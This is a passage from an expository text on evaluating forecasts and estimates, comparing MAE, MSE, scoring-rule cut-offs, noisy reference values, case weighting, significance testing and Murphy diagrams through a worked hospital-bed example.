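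Doctors' cut-offs also cluster. Melissa Assel and others argued in 2017 that the Brier score gives weight to cut-offs no clinician would consider plausible. For some decisions, such as whether to take a biopsy, only cut-offs from about 5 to 20 per cent may be relevant. Weighting all cut-offs evenly would then put 85 per cent of the weight outside that range. Flores and colleagues accept the point and average over the relevant range only, as a later section explains.

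Some researchers choose uneven weights deliberately. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores AI agents on their predictions of whether they will complete a task. One of its rules puts the most weight on a cut-off of 25 per cent to penalise agents that predict success and then fail, since overconfidence can delay handing the task to a human.

Clustered cut-offs can reverse a ranking by either metric, as a single cut-off of 45 or 19 beds did. If all the cut-offs lie between 40 and 50 beds, the managers should prefer A, even though B has the lower MAE. If all the cut-offs lie between 10 and 40, the managers should prefer B, even though A has the lower MSE.

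Forecast systems with equal scores can still differ greatly in their value to particular users. Taggart simulated 10,000 forecasts from two systems whose MSEs, 4.14 and 4.02, were too close to show which was better. Cut-offs below 10 accounted for 0.61 of the first system's MSE and 2.65 of the second's, while cut-offs above 10 accounted for 3.53 and 1.36. The first system is better for users with cut-offs below about 8, and the second is better for the rest. A Murphy diagram, which plots the average elementary score against the cut-off, shows such differences (covered two sections later).

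Whether cut-offs are evenly spread also depends on the scale. Cut-offs spread evenly in beds are not spread evenly in the logarithm of beds, where the distance from 10 to 20 is the same as from 20 to 40. If every wrong decision causes the same loss and the cut-offs are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, the average loss is proportional to the absolute error in the logarithm. This error is 0.089 for A and 0.035 for B, a much bigger advantage for B than in MAE. These averages also require cut-offs to be unrelated to the cases. If managers raise their cut-offs in busy weeks, an even spread over the whole year is not enough to guarantee them.

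MSE still gives an upper bound on the average loss when the cut-offs are only roughly even. Suppose no cut-off is more than $M$ times as common as it would be under an even spread. Sharma's results then imply that the average loss is at most $M/2$ times the MSE of the estimated probabilities against the true ones, and that no smaller multiple would hold in every case. In one of Sharma's examples, with three possible groups of users, $M$ is about 3.5, so the average loss for each group is at most about 1.75 times MSE, compared with exactly half of MSE for even cut-offs.

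No such multiple exists if many users share exactly the same cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 50 per cent, the true probability is 49 per cent and the estimate is 51 per cent. The expected loss is 0.01, which is 25 times the squared error. If the true probability is 49.9 per cent and the estimate is 50.1 per cent, the expected loss is 250 times the squared error. A later section deals with users who know their cut-off.

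The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that if the calibration part is close to zero, the loss from poor calibration is small under every bounded proper scoring rule. It is therefore also small for users with any mixture of cut-offs, provided their stakes are limited. There is no such guarantee for refinement, and Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on the spherical score.

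How often clustering matters in practice is less clear. Sharma fitted models to simulated data with the Brier score and with a loss designed for the three groups of users. When the models were too simple to capture the true pattern, the average loss of the worst-off group was 0.01697 with the Brier score and 0.01698 with the tailored loss. So fitting with the Brier score's even weights did these users almost no harm. But the test covered only two simulated settings and one simple kind of model. It also changed only the loss used for fitting. Someone comparing finished methods may still find that one of them makes its errors in the range where the cut-offs lie, as the managers with cut-offs between 40 and 50 beds did.

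## Choosing the reference value, the point estimate and the weights

Many inference methods produce a probability distribution, so an evaluator must reduce it to one number before computing MAE or MSE. The evaluator must also decide what to compare that number with and how much weight to give each case. Any of these choices can change which method scores better, even when the metric suits the decision.

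### The mean or the median

Suppose a clinic will need 5 beds next week with probability 0.8 and 30 beds with probability 0.2. The mean is 10 and the median is 5. Two analysts know these probabilities, but one reports the mean and the other the median.

| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the mean) | 0.8 × 5² + 0.2 × 20² = 100 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 |
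| 5 (the median) | 0.2 × 25² = 125 | 0.2 × 25 = 5 |

The analysts know exactly the same things, yet MSE favours the first and MAE favours the second. For squared error, let $\mu$ be the mean of the outcome $Y$. Writing $x - Y$ as $(x - \mu) + (\mu - Y)$ and squaring gives

$$E\left[(x - Y)^2\right] = (x - \mu)^2 + \text{Var}(Y)$$

The cross term disappears because $\mu - Y$ is zero on average. The report $x$ affects only the first term, which is smallest when $x = \mu$.

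For absolute error, consider raising the report slightly. The error grows by that amount if the outcome is below the report and shrinks by the same amount if it is above. The slope of the expected absolute error is therefore

$$P(Y < x) - P(Y > x)$$

As the point estimate increases, the expected absolute error falls while the outcome is more likely to be above the estimate than below it, and rises once the reverse is true. The expected error is therefore lowest at the median.

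Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed how misleading a mismatch can be. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters. The statistician knows how the values arise and reports the true mean each day. The optimist always reports 5, and the pessimist always reports 0.05. The last row of the table shows a forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who reports the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error.

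| Forecaster | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |
| Best report for each metric | 5.07 | 0.86 |

The pessimist has a slightly lower MAE than the statistician, even though the pessimist uses no data. The asset's value is heavily skewed, with a median only 0.455 times its mean, so a constant estimate near zero does well on absolute error.

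Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the metric in advance or asking them for a specific feature of the distribution, such as the mean. He found that common practice was to do neither. Forecasters asked just to "predict" an outcome may report means, medians or something else. If a ward is empty on most nights, for example, the median forecast may be zero every night while the mean is above zero. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, adds that it usually makes no sense to score the same point forecast with several metrics.

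An evaluator who has the full distributions should therefore score each method's means by MSE and its medians by MAE. Some methods give only one number, such as a language model asked how many beds a clinic will need. If a user acts on that number and their loss is proportional to the size of the error, MAE still measures that loss. In Gneiting's simulation, such a user would have lost slightly less by following the pessimist than by following the statistician's means. This does not show that the pessimist knows more, because the same user would have lost even less by following the statistician's medians.

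### Exact answers and actual outcomes

The formula for expected squared error also helps separate an algorithm's mistakes from uncertainty that no method can remove. Suppose the exact posterior mean is 10 and an approximate algorithm reports 5. If the model is right, the algorithm's expected squared error against actual outcomes is 25 + 100, where 25 is its squared distance from the exact mean and 100 is the variance of the outcome, which is the same for every method. When an evaluator subtracts one method's MSE from another's, the variance cancels, and the expected difference depends only on how far each method is from the exact mean.

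The same split applies in a simulation where the evaluator draws the true value from the prior and then generates data from it. Many true values could have produced the same data, and they vary around the exact posterior mean, so even exact inference has an MSE above zero against the true values. An evaluator who can compute the exact posterior mean should compare the algorithm with it directly, because this removes this variance from the MSE.

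A comparison with the exact posterior assumes that the model is right. If the model is wrong and the clinic's true average need is 6 beds, the approximate answer of 5 is closer to the truth than the exact answer of 10 and will have the lower MSE against outcomes. Someone developing the algorithm should still treat the 5 as an error, because the same approximation may be less accurate than the exact answer under another model, but someone choosing a method for the clinic should judge it by its error against outcomes.

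Comparing means also cannot detect a wrong spread. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues note that variational approximation, a popular fast method, underestimates the spread of the posterior. An approximation could have the right mean and still give the wrong high quantile, which a user needs when shortages cost more than surpluses.

Absolute error does not split in this way. Let $M$ be the median and $F(t)$ the probability that the outcome is at most $t$. The extra expected absolute error from reporting $x$ instead of $M$ is

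$$E|x - Y| - E|M - Y| = \int_M^x \left(2F(t) - 1\right) dt$$

For the clinic, $F$ is 0.8 between 5 and 30, so each bed reported above 5 in that range raises the expected absolute error by 0.6, and each bed below 5 raises it by 1. If the probability of needing 5 beds were 0.6 instead of 0.8, each bed above 5 would add only 0.2. The extra error depends on the shape of the distribution as well as the distance from the median, so the difference between two methods' MAEs does not show how far each method is from the exact answer.

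MAE can penalise an algorithm for reporting the exact posterior mean when errors are measured against outcomes. Measured against the exact posterior mean of 10, a report of 10 has an absolute error of 0 and a report of 5 has an absolute error of 5. Measured against outcomes, their expected absolute errors are 8 and 5, so the report of 5 ranks better. Under MSE, the report of 10 ranks better in both cases.

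### Noisy measurements

Sometimes the recorded outcome is itself wrong. Suppose the clinic needs 10 beds every week, but late paperwork makes its records show 5 beds in four weeks out of five and 30 in the fifth. The records are right on average. Measured against them, a method that always reports the true need of 10 has an MSE of 100 and an MAE of 8, while a method that always reports 5 has an MSE of 125 and an MAE of 5. The second method has the lower MAE even though it understates the need every week.

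Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, worked out which losses avoid this problem for forecasts of the variance of an asset's daily return. Nobody can observe that variance, even afterwards, so researchers often use the square of the day's return instead. If the expected return is zero, the squared return equals the variance on average, but it is very noisy. If returns also follow a normal distribution, the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is less than half the true variance. Of nine losses common in such work, only squared error and QLIKE, $\ln x + y/x$, made the true variance the best forecast.

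Patton then proved that, under mild conditions, a loss keeps the right ranking for every unbiased measurement only if it belongs to a family of losses whose best report is the mean. Leonard Savage's formula from the previous section, $\phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y - x)$, shows why these losses keep the ranking. In the difference between two reports' losses, $\phi(y)$ cancels and $y$ appears only in linear terms. Replacing $y$ with a measurement that is right on average therefore leaves the expected difference unchanged. Squared error is the only loss in this family that depends only on the error.

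Noise in the reference values can reverse a ranking by MAE even when the noise is symmetric. In the bed data from the first section, B has the lower MAE, at 1.6 against 2 for A. Suppose the recorded needs also contain normal noise with a standard deviation of ten beds. The expected MAE is then 8.14 for A and 8.46 for B, so A now ranks first. The noise smooths out the kink in absolute error at zero, so a small error adds almost nothing to the expected absolute error, while a large one adds much more, as with squared error. The noise raises both expected MSEs by 100, to 104 for A and 112.8 for B, so A's is still 8.8 lower.

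Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, extend Patton's result beyond variances. They show that only forecasts of the mean can be ranked safely with noisy measurements, and that ranking forecasts of the median would require the measurement and the true outcome to have identical distributions. They urge extreme caution about published comparisons that use absolute error for inflation and economic growth, which statistical offices cannot measure exactly. But this objection applies only if the user's loss depends on the true value. A clinic that may have to treat 5 patients or 30 should compare forecasts with the actual number of patients, however much it varies.

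The result also does not make MSE safe with every measurement. If the records always miss two beds, a method that is always two beds too low will look perfect. Nagata and Oya (2012) argue in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic* that realised variance, the sum of squared returns within the day, is probably biased in practice.

Two losses that both withstand noise can still rank forecasts differently. Patton compared two simple forecasts of the variance of IBM's share returns over 2,500 days. One did better under QLIKE, significantly so with the better measurements, while the other did better under MSE, though not significantly. Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, show that such rankings may be completely contradictory, and they criticise the practice of using only losses that withstand noise.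 Their criticism is fair, because resistance to noise ensures that the measurement does not distort the ranking, but the evaluator still needs a reason to think that the loss resembles the user's.

### Units and large cases

Multiplying every estimate and outcome by 100 multiplies MAE by 100 and MSE by 10,000, but does not change which method scores better. A change of units matters when an evaluator averages over quantities measured in different units. If half the cases are in beds and half in euros, switching from euros to cents multiplies the squared errors of the euro cases by 10,000 and leaves the bed cases with almost no influence on MSE.

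Cases measured in the same unit can cause a similar problem if they differ greatly in size. Suppose a health authority compares two methods, C and D, at nine clinics that need 10 beds each and one hospital that needs 1,000.

| Method | Error at each clinic | Error at the hospital | MAE | MSE | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 30 | 3.9 | 90.9 | 9.3% |
| D | 5 | 20 | 6.5 | 62.5 | 45.2% |

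D has the lower MSE, although it is off by half at nine out of ten sites. The hospital accounts for 99 per cent of C's total squared error, so the comparison depends almost entirely on that site.

The Makridakis Competition had the same problem. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, recount that Arnold Zellner declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Christopher Chatfield then showed that just five series dominated the RMSE rankings. Armstrong and Collopy also divided some of the competition's series into groups and ranked the methods separately in each. The average correlation between the rankings from two groups was 0.20 for RMSE, compared with 0.50 for the mean percentage error and 0.70 for a count of how often a method beat a forecast of no change.

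They concluded that RMSE is too unreliable for comparing accuracy across series. But the count ignores the size of each error, and they acknowledged that RMSE describes errors in terms more useful to decision-makers than the other measures they tested. A measure can give stable rankings even if it has little to do with the user's loss.

Large cases should sometimes have more influence on the average error. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) defends the use of absolute error for COVID-19 forecasts in the United States, even though the largest states dominate the average. Forecasting 200 deaths when 400 people die should receive a larger penalty than forecasting 2 when 4 die, although both forecasts are 50 per cent too low. If the health authority's loss is proportional to the shortage of beds, at the same rate at every site, it should use MAE and prefer C. If its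 loss is quadratic with the same coefficient at every site, D is better despite the large percentage errors.

### Percentage and scaled errors

Dividing each error by the outcome puts clinics and hospitals on the same scale, but it also changes which report is best. Suppose a clinic will need 10 beds with probability 0.3 and 40 with probability 0.7. The expected percentage error is 79 per cent for reporting the mean (31), 90 per cent for reporting the median (40) and 53 per cent for reporting 10. Reporting 40 when the clinic needs 10 is an error of 300 per cent, while reporting 10 when it needs 40 is an error of only 75 per cent. For a positive quantity, the percentage error of an underestimate is at most 100 per cent, while that of an overestimate has no limit.

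When the absolute error is divided by the outcome, as in percentage error, the best forecast is the median of a distribution in which each outcome's probability is divided by the outcome's size and then rescaled. This favours low forecasts, and the pessimist in Gneiting's simulation had a mean percentage error about one-eighteenth of the statistician's. Dividing by the forecast instead favours high forecasts, and the optimist scored best on that measure. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* reports the same pattern among methods of combining stock-price forecasts. Methods that always gave lower figures than the mean or median generally scored better on percentage error, while those that always gave higher figures ranked better when the error was divided by the forecast.

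A safer way to remove the scale is to divide all the errors in one series by the same number. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides by the average change from one period to the next. In the bed data, the need rises by ten beds each week, so MASE is 0.2 for A and 0.16 for B. Within one series, MASE ranks methods the same way as MAE, and the best report is still the median.

Across several series, however, scaling gives more weight to errors in steady series than in volatile ones. This is sensible if the aim is to compare how well methods predict relative to the difficulty of the task. But the weights may not match the user's costs, because an unexpected patient can cost as much in a volatile ward as in a steady one.

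### Adding losses when the stakes differ

Coleman (2025), in *Total Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, asks how to combine the losses from separate cases into one total. He assumes that every case has the same loss function, which he calls impartiality. He then sets two conditions for the total:

- Anonymity: exchanging the losses of two cases leaves the total unchanged.
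- Monotonicity: a larger loss in any case makes the total larger.

The second condition rules out the median loss and the largest loss, since both ignore changes in most of the cases. Coleman concludes that the total must be a sum, a product, a weighted sum with weights that depend on each loss's rank, or an increasing function of one of these. Weighting by rank could, for example, make the worst losses count more.

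His conditions do not narrow the choice quite this far. The proof considers adding, multiplying and sorting, but other totals also meet both conditions, such as the sum of all the losses plus the sum of the products of every pair. Coleman's better argument for the plain sum is that it agrees with expected utility. If the authority's total utility is the sum of its utility at each site, its total decision loss is the sum of the losses. A product makes little sense for most decisions. In the bed data, B's product would be zero because of its four perfect weeks, however many beds short it was in the fifth.

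Impartiality fails when an error matters more at some sites than at others for reasons other than size. A missing intensive-care bed is worse than a missing bed in a recovery ward. The evaluator can then give each case a weight $w_i$ for its stakes:

$$\text{weighted MSE} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (x_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights need not be precise. Suppose every clinic has a weight of 1 and the hospital a weight of $w$. The total is $9 + 900w$ for C and $225 + 400w$ for D, so C is better only if $w$ is below 0.43. An authority can choose D without settling on an exact weight if it is sure that an error of one bed matters at least half as much at the hospital as at a clinic.

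Weights that depend on the outcome need more care, because they change the best report. With weights $w(Y)$, the report that minimises the expected weighted squared error is

$$\frac{E[w(Y)\,Y]}{E[w(Y)]}$$

For the clinic that needs 5 beds with probability 0.8 and 30 with probability 0.2, dividing the squared error by the outcome lowers the best report from 10 to 6. The logarithmic utility from an earlier section has a loss of roughly the squared error divided by twice the need, yet its best report is still the mean. The two results differ because the approximation holds only for small errors, and the errors here, 5 and 20 beds, are large. An evaluator who knows the exact loss should use it. Otherwise it is safer to base the weights on facts known before the outcome, such as the type of ward, because such weights leave the mean as the best report in each case.

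### Sampling error

A lower average loss in one set of cases may be due to chance. To judge this, the evaluator can subtract one method's loss from the other's in each case and calculate the standard error of the average difference. If $d_i$ is the difference in case $i$ and the cases are independent,

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the } d_i}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In the bed data, A's squared error minus B's is 4 in each of the first four weeks and −60 in the fifth. The average is −8.8, with a standard error of 12.8. For absolute error, the average difference is 0.4 and the standard error is 1.6. Five weeks are far too few to establish either ranking.

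Pairing the losses case by case usually gives a more precise answer than comparing two separate averages, because both methods tend to do badly in the same difficult cases. The variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(L_A) + \text{Var}(L_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(L_A, L_B)}{n}$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the two methods' losses in a single case. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing for tests of language models and calls the gain "free". In his example, where the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, he puts the reduction in variance at one third, but the formula gives one half. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing as a general practice.

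The gain can be larger when the outcome is noisy. For the clinic with a mean of 10, a report of 10 has a squared error of either 25 or 400, and a report of 5 has a squared error of either 0 or 625. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the average difference of 25 at the usual 5 per cent level requires about 126 independent weeks if both reports are scored in the same weeks, or about 1,070 weeks for each report if they are scored in separate weeks. Comparing both reports with the exact mean would show the difference immediately. Hoga and Dimitriadis prove more generally that less noisy reference values make it easier to tell methods apart. In their study of US economic growth, a more precise measure of growth gave stronger evidence that forecasts made one quarter ahead beat those made earlier.

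The simple standard error is too small when cases come in related groups. Miller found that allowing for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. The same problem arises when cases come from several wards in the same influenza season.

For forecasts over time, researchers commonly use the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference in loss by a standard error that allows for correlation between nearby periods. A ratio above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as significant. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) warns that the test can perform poorly in small samples.

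Squared error makes all these calculations more fragile when extreme errors are common. Suppose the probability of an error larger than $e$ falls roughly in proportion to $e^{-\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the tail index. The variance is finite only if $\kappa$ is above 2. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, point out that squaring the errors halves the index. If errors have an index of 3, their variance is finite, but their squares have an index of 1.5 and an infinite variance. MSE still has a finite expected value, but a single new case can move the average a long way even in a large sample, and the usual standard error is unreliable. MAE does not have this problem at an index of 3.

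In simulations with heavy-tailed loss differences, Frederiksen and colleagues found that a test meant to give false positives 5 per cent of the time could give them 70 per cent of the time, however large the sample. In *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, Franses (2015) had recommended the Diebold–Mariano test for squared, absolute and scaled errors, but not for percentage errors, which can become extremely large when the outcome is near zero. His simulations used normally distributed data, so they do not show that the test is reliable for squared errors with heavy tails.

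Frederiksen and colleagues propose subsampling instead. The evaluator recalculates the test statistic on many shorter stretches of the data and uses the spread of the results to decide what counts as a large difference. They applied it to forecasts of extreme losses on emerging-market currencies, scored by a quantile loss. The standard test favoured one sophisticated model over all nine competitors. With subsampling, they found no significant evidence that simple forecasts based on a moving window of past data were worse than any of the sophisticated ones.

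Evaluators can also check how much a result depends on the largest cases by leaving them out. Without week five, B's MSE in the bed data is zero and A's is still 4, so A's advantage comes entirely from that week. This is a reason to collect more weeks of data, but not to discard week five. For a manager with the quadratic utility, B's shortfall that week was a real loss of 32, and switching to MAE to get a steadier result would understate it.

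## Testing whether a ranking holds under other losses

An evaluator who does not know the users' utility functions can still test whether the ranking depends on them. If one method has the lower average loss under every loss a user might plausibly have, the evaluator can choose it without knowing the exact utility function. The simplest check is to compute both MAE and MSE, although agreement between them leaves most other losses untested.

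### When MAE and MSE disagree

As the first section noted, MAE and MSE must agree when both methods have unbiased normal errors, but bias can make them disagree. The formulas that Diebold and Shin use show why. If the errors have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{MSE} = \mu^2 + \sigma^2 \qquad \text{MAE} = \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2} + \mu\left[1 - 2\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

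where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. When $\mu$ is zero for both methods, both metrics simply increase with $\sigma$. For an extreme case of bias, suppose one method is always 0.9 too high and another's errors follow the standard normal distribution. The constant error has the lower MSE, at 0.81 against 1, but the higher MAE, at 0.9 against about 0.80. About 63 per cent of the normal errors are smaller than 0.9, but the rest include some large ones, which count for more in MSE. A user who noticed the constant error could subtract 0.9 and have perfect estimates, so evaluators should look for bias before they conclude that the choice depends on the metric.

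Asking users to compare concrete sets of errors can sometimes settle a disagreement between losses. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) describes how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology chose a loss for its forecasts of daily maximum temperature. Its staff had only anecdotal evidence of which errors bothered the public, but they could state two preferences. They preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. They also preferred one error of 9°C and one perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C. MSE fits only the first preference, and MAE fits only the second. The Huber loss fits both if it changes from quadratic to linear at 3°C.

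Some benchmarks now report both an absolute and a squared measure as a routine check. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 25 methods of forecasting monthly sales to 1,887 business customers. They used MASE and its squared counterpart, the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), because "agreement between them is evidence and disagreement is a warning". A seasonal trend method beat the company's existing method on RMSSE (1.062 against 1.090) but lost on MASE (1.229 against 1.216), although its averages cover about a tenth fewer cases because it needed more history. LightGBM beat the existing method on both measures but did significantly worse in a test that pooled absolute errors across all customers, probably because large customers dominate the pooled errors. An evaluator should therefore check that both metrics weight the cases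 in the same way before attributing a disagreement to the choice between absolute and squared error.

Agreement between MAE and MSE does not guarantee that a ranking holds under other losses. In the earlier example, method A is two beds off every week, while B is right for four weeks and then eight beds short. If B had been 11 beds short instead, A would have had both the lower MAE (2 against 2.2) and the lower MSE (4 against 24.2). But a manager who pays a fixed fine whenever an estimate is more than one bed off would still prefer B, because A would lead to a fine every week and B only once.

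### Comparing the sizes of the errors

A stronger check compares the whole distribution of error sizes. For a loss $L$ that treats overestimates and underestimates alike and is zero when there is no error, the expected loss is

$$E\left[L(|e|)\right] = \int_0^\infty L'(t)\,P(|e| > t)\,dt$$

The weighted sum from the first section implies that if one method is no more likely than the other to have an absolute error larger than $t$, for every $t$, its expected loss is no higher under any loss that never falls as the absolute error grows. Statisticians call such a method's absolute errors stochastically smaller. MAE and MSE agree for unbiased normal errors because the method with the smaller standard deviation has stochastically smaller absolute errors, so its expected loss is no higher under any other loss of this kind.

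If both methods have the same number of cases, the evaluator can do the check by sorting each method's absolute errors from smallest to largest and comparing them position by position. A's list is 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and B's is 0, 0, 0, 0, 8. B's error is smaller in the first four positions and larger in the last, so neither method dominates the other.

A is better than B exactly when one error of eight beds is worse than five errors of two beds, that is, when $L(8) > 5L(2)$. If loss is proportional to the error raised to the power $p$, this requires $4^p > 5$, or $p$ above about 1.16. MAE has $p = 1$, so B scores only slightly better on it. A manager may find it easier to compare one error of eight beds with five errors of two than to describe a whole loss function.

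Dominance is easier to establish if the evaluator assumes that the loss is convex, meaning that each additional bed of error adds at least as much loss as the one before. Every symmetric convex loss is a mixture of losses that ignore errors up to some tolerance $k$ and add a fixed amount for each bed beyond it. *Ranking Forecasts by Stochastic Error Distance, Information and Reliability Measures* (2018) calls the part beyond a tolerance the excess error. If a method has the lower average excess at every tolerance, counting errors within the tolerance as zero, it has the lower average loss under every symmetric convex loss. The bed data fail this check too. With no tolerance, the average excess is the MAE, which is lower for B. The methods tie at a tolerance of half a bed, and at one bed the average excess is 1 for A and 1.4 for B.

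Jin, Corradi and Swanson (2016), in *Robust Forecast Comparison*, drop the assumption that the two directions cost the same. Let $F_1(e)$ and $F_2(e)$ be the shares of each method's errors at or below $e$. They prove that the first method does at least as well under every loss that never falls as the error moves away from zero if and only if

$$F_1(e) \le F_2(e) \ \text{ for } e < 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad F_1(e) \ge F_2(e) \ \text{ for } e \ge 0$$

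For convex losses, the ranking holds if the higher-ranked model's average excess is no higher than the other model's at any tolerance, with overestimates and underestimates checked separately. Plotting the differences between the two models shows where the condition fails.

In the bed data, B never overestimates, so it is better on surpluses. On shortfalls, the average excess beyond a tolerance $k$ is $0.4(2 - k)$ for A, falling to zero at two beds, and $0.2(8 - k)$ for B, falling to zero at eight. A's average excess is lower at every tolerance below eight beds. Under any convex loss, therefore, A does at least as well on shortfalls and B does at least as well on surpluses, so the choice depends on how much worse a missing bed is than a surplus one. If both losses are proportional to the number of beds, A is better when the loss per missing bed is more than 1.5 times the loss per surplus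 bed.

These comparisons describe only the cases in the sample. To test whether they hold more generally, Jin and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a benchmark method does at least as well as every competitor under every loss in the class. The test statistic is the largest violation of this hypothesis in the data. A bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, shows how large a violation chance alone would produce. If the test does not reject the hypothesis, they would discard the competitors. That seems premature when data are scarce, because the test may have missed a violation. In their simulations, the test for general losses rejected true hypotheses too often at some settings with 100 cases, but worked well with 1,000. Jin and colleagues recommend the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test when the evaluator knows the loss, because it is better at detecting differences under that loss.

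Corradi, Jin and Swanson (2023), in *Robust forecast superiority testing*, found that the original tests have the correct rate of false positives only in the least favourable case, which in the simulations is when all the methods have the same error distribution. Their newer tests remove this restriction, so they are the better choice for a new evaluation.

All these tests cover only losses that depend on the error alone. Suppose a hospital needs 10 beds one week and 50 the next. One method estimates 14 and 50, while another estimates 10 and 55. The first method's absolute errors are stochastically smaller, but under the logarithmic utility its total loss is 0.64, compared with 0.23 for the second, because its error came in the week when an error of a given size adds more loss. Users whose loss also depends on the size of the quantity being estimated need a different check.

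### Building a Murphy diagram

A Murphy diagram plots each method's average elementary score against the cut-off. For users who act on the mean, a wrong decision scores the distance from the truth to the cut-off, and the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a cut-off $\theta$ and find the cases in which it lies between the estimate and the truth.
2. Add up the distances from $\theta$ to the truth in those cases and divide by the total number of cases.
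3. Repeat for other cut-offs, plot the results as a curve, and draw the other method's curve on the same axes.

At a cut-off of 46 beds, for example, only week five affects the scores. The true need of 50 is above the cut-off and B's estimate of 42 is below it, so B scores 4 that week, or 0.8 on average over five weeks. A's estimate of 52 is also above it, so A scores zero. The table gives the height of each curve at several cut-offs.

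| Cut-off in beds | Week in which a method errs | Average score of A | Average score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 19 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 25 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 31 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 39 | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 42 | 5 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 46 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 51 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |

A's curve consists of five triangles, each 0.4 high, at 10 to 12, 18 to 20, 30 to 32, 38 to 40 and 50 to 52 beds. B's is a single triangle that starts at a height of 1.6 at 42 beds and falls to zero at 50. A is better for cut-offs from 42 to 50, B is better wherever A has a triangle, and they tie elsewhere, so neither method dominates. The area under each curve is half the method's MSE, so comparing the MSEs doesn't show that B is better in five ranges of cut-offs.

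For users who act on the median, the evaluator scores every wrong decision as 1, whatever the distance. Both curves then equal 0.2 wherever they are not zero, and the areas under them are the two MAEs. These curves do not determine the ranking either.

The evaluator can check for dominance without trying every possible cut-off. Ehm and colleagues show that, for the mean, the difference between two methods' curves jumps only at the methods' estimates and is a straight line in between. If one method is at least as good as the other at and just below every estimate, it is at least as good everywhere. For the median, the evaluator checks the estimates and the true values. In the bed data, neither method dominates, because B is better just below 12 beds and A is better at 42.

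If one method's curve for the mean is never higher than another's, its average loss is no higher under any loss that is consistent for the mean, because each of those losses is a weighted average of the curve's heights. Among these losses, only squared error depends on the error alone, so a ranking can pass the test on error sizes and fail this one, as in the example with 10 and 50 beds.

### Murphy diagrams in practice

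Ehm and colleagues used the diagram to compare two methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre in the US Pacific Northwest. One method switched between weather regimes and used data from other places. The other was a simple autoregression, which predicts a quantity from its own recent values. The data covered 5,136 hours from May to November 2003. For forecasts of the mean, the regime-switching method did better on the diagram. A second plot showed the difference between the curves, with a 95 per cent confidence band at each cut-off.

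The regime-switching method did better than the autoregression at forecasting the 90 per cent quantile of wind speed. Wind speeds stayed below its forecasts 89.7 per cent of the time, against 90.9 per cent for the autoregression. Both were close to the target, but the regime-switching forecasts were lower on average, at 9.2 metres per second against 9.7, and so gave a tighter upper bound. A user could reasonably choose the regime-switching method here without working out a full utility function.

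A comparison of recession forecasts gave a less certain result. Over 186 quarters, professional forecasters' probabilities of a US recession in the current quarter had lower (better) average scores than a statistical model's at every cut-off, but the confidence bands for the difference excluded zero only at low cut-offs. Someone who would act at a small probability of recession therefore had good evidence for choosing the professionals, while someone who would act only at a high probability had much less.

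Dominance is often absent even within a sample. Ehm and colleagues also examined artificial data, modelled on a real survey, in which ten forecasters gave probabilities for 21 events, and found a dominant forecaster in only three of the 45 pairs. Delong and Wüthrich (2026) give a reason to expect this in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*. For calibrated estimates, Murphy curves cross as many times as Lorenz curves, which show how unequally a set of estimates is distributed, and Lorenz curves that never cross are very rare in practice.

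A single crossing still allows a conclusion about some other losses. Suppose one method is better at all cut-offs below some point and worse above it, and its MSE is no higher. MSE weights every cut-off equally, so the method's gains at low cut-offs are at least as large as its losses at high ones. Any loss whose weight falls as the cut-off rises gives the gains relatively more weight, so the method does better under all such losses, including the one from the logarithmic utility. Delong and Wüthrich prove related results for calibrated estimates.

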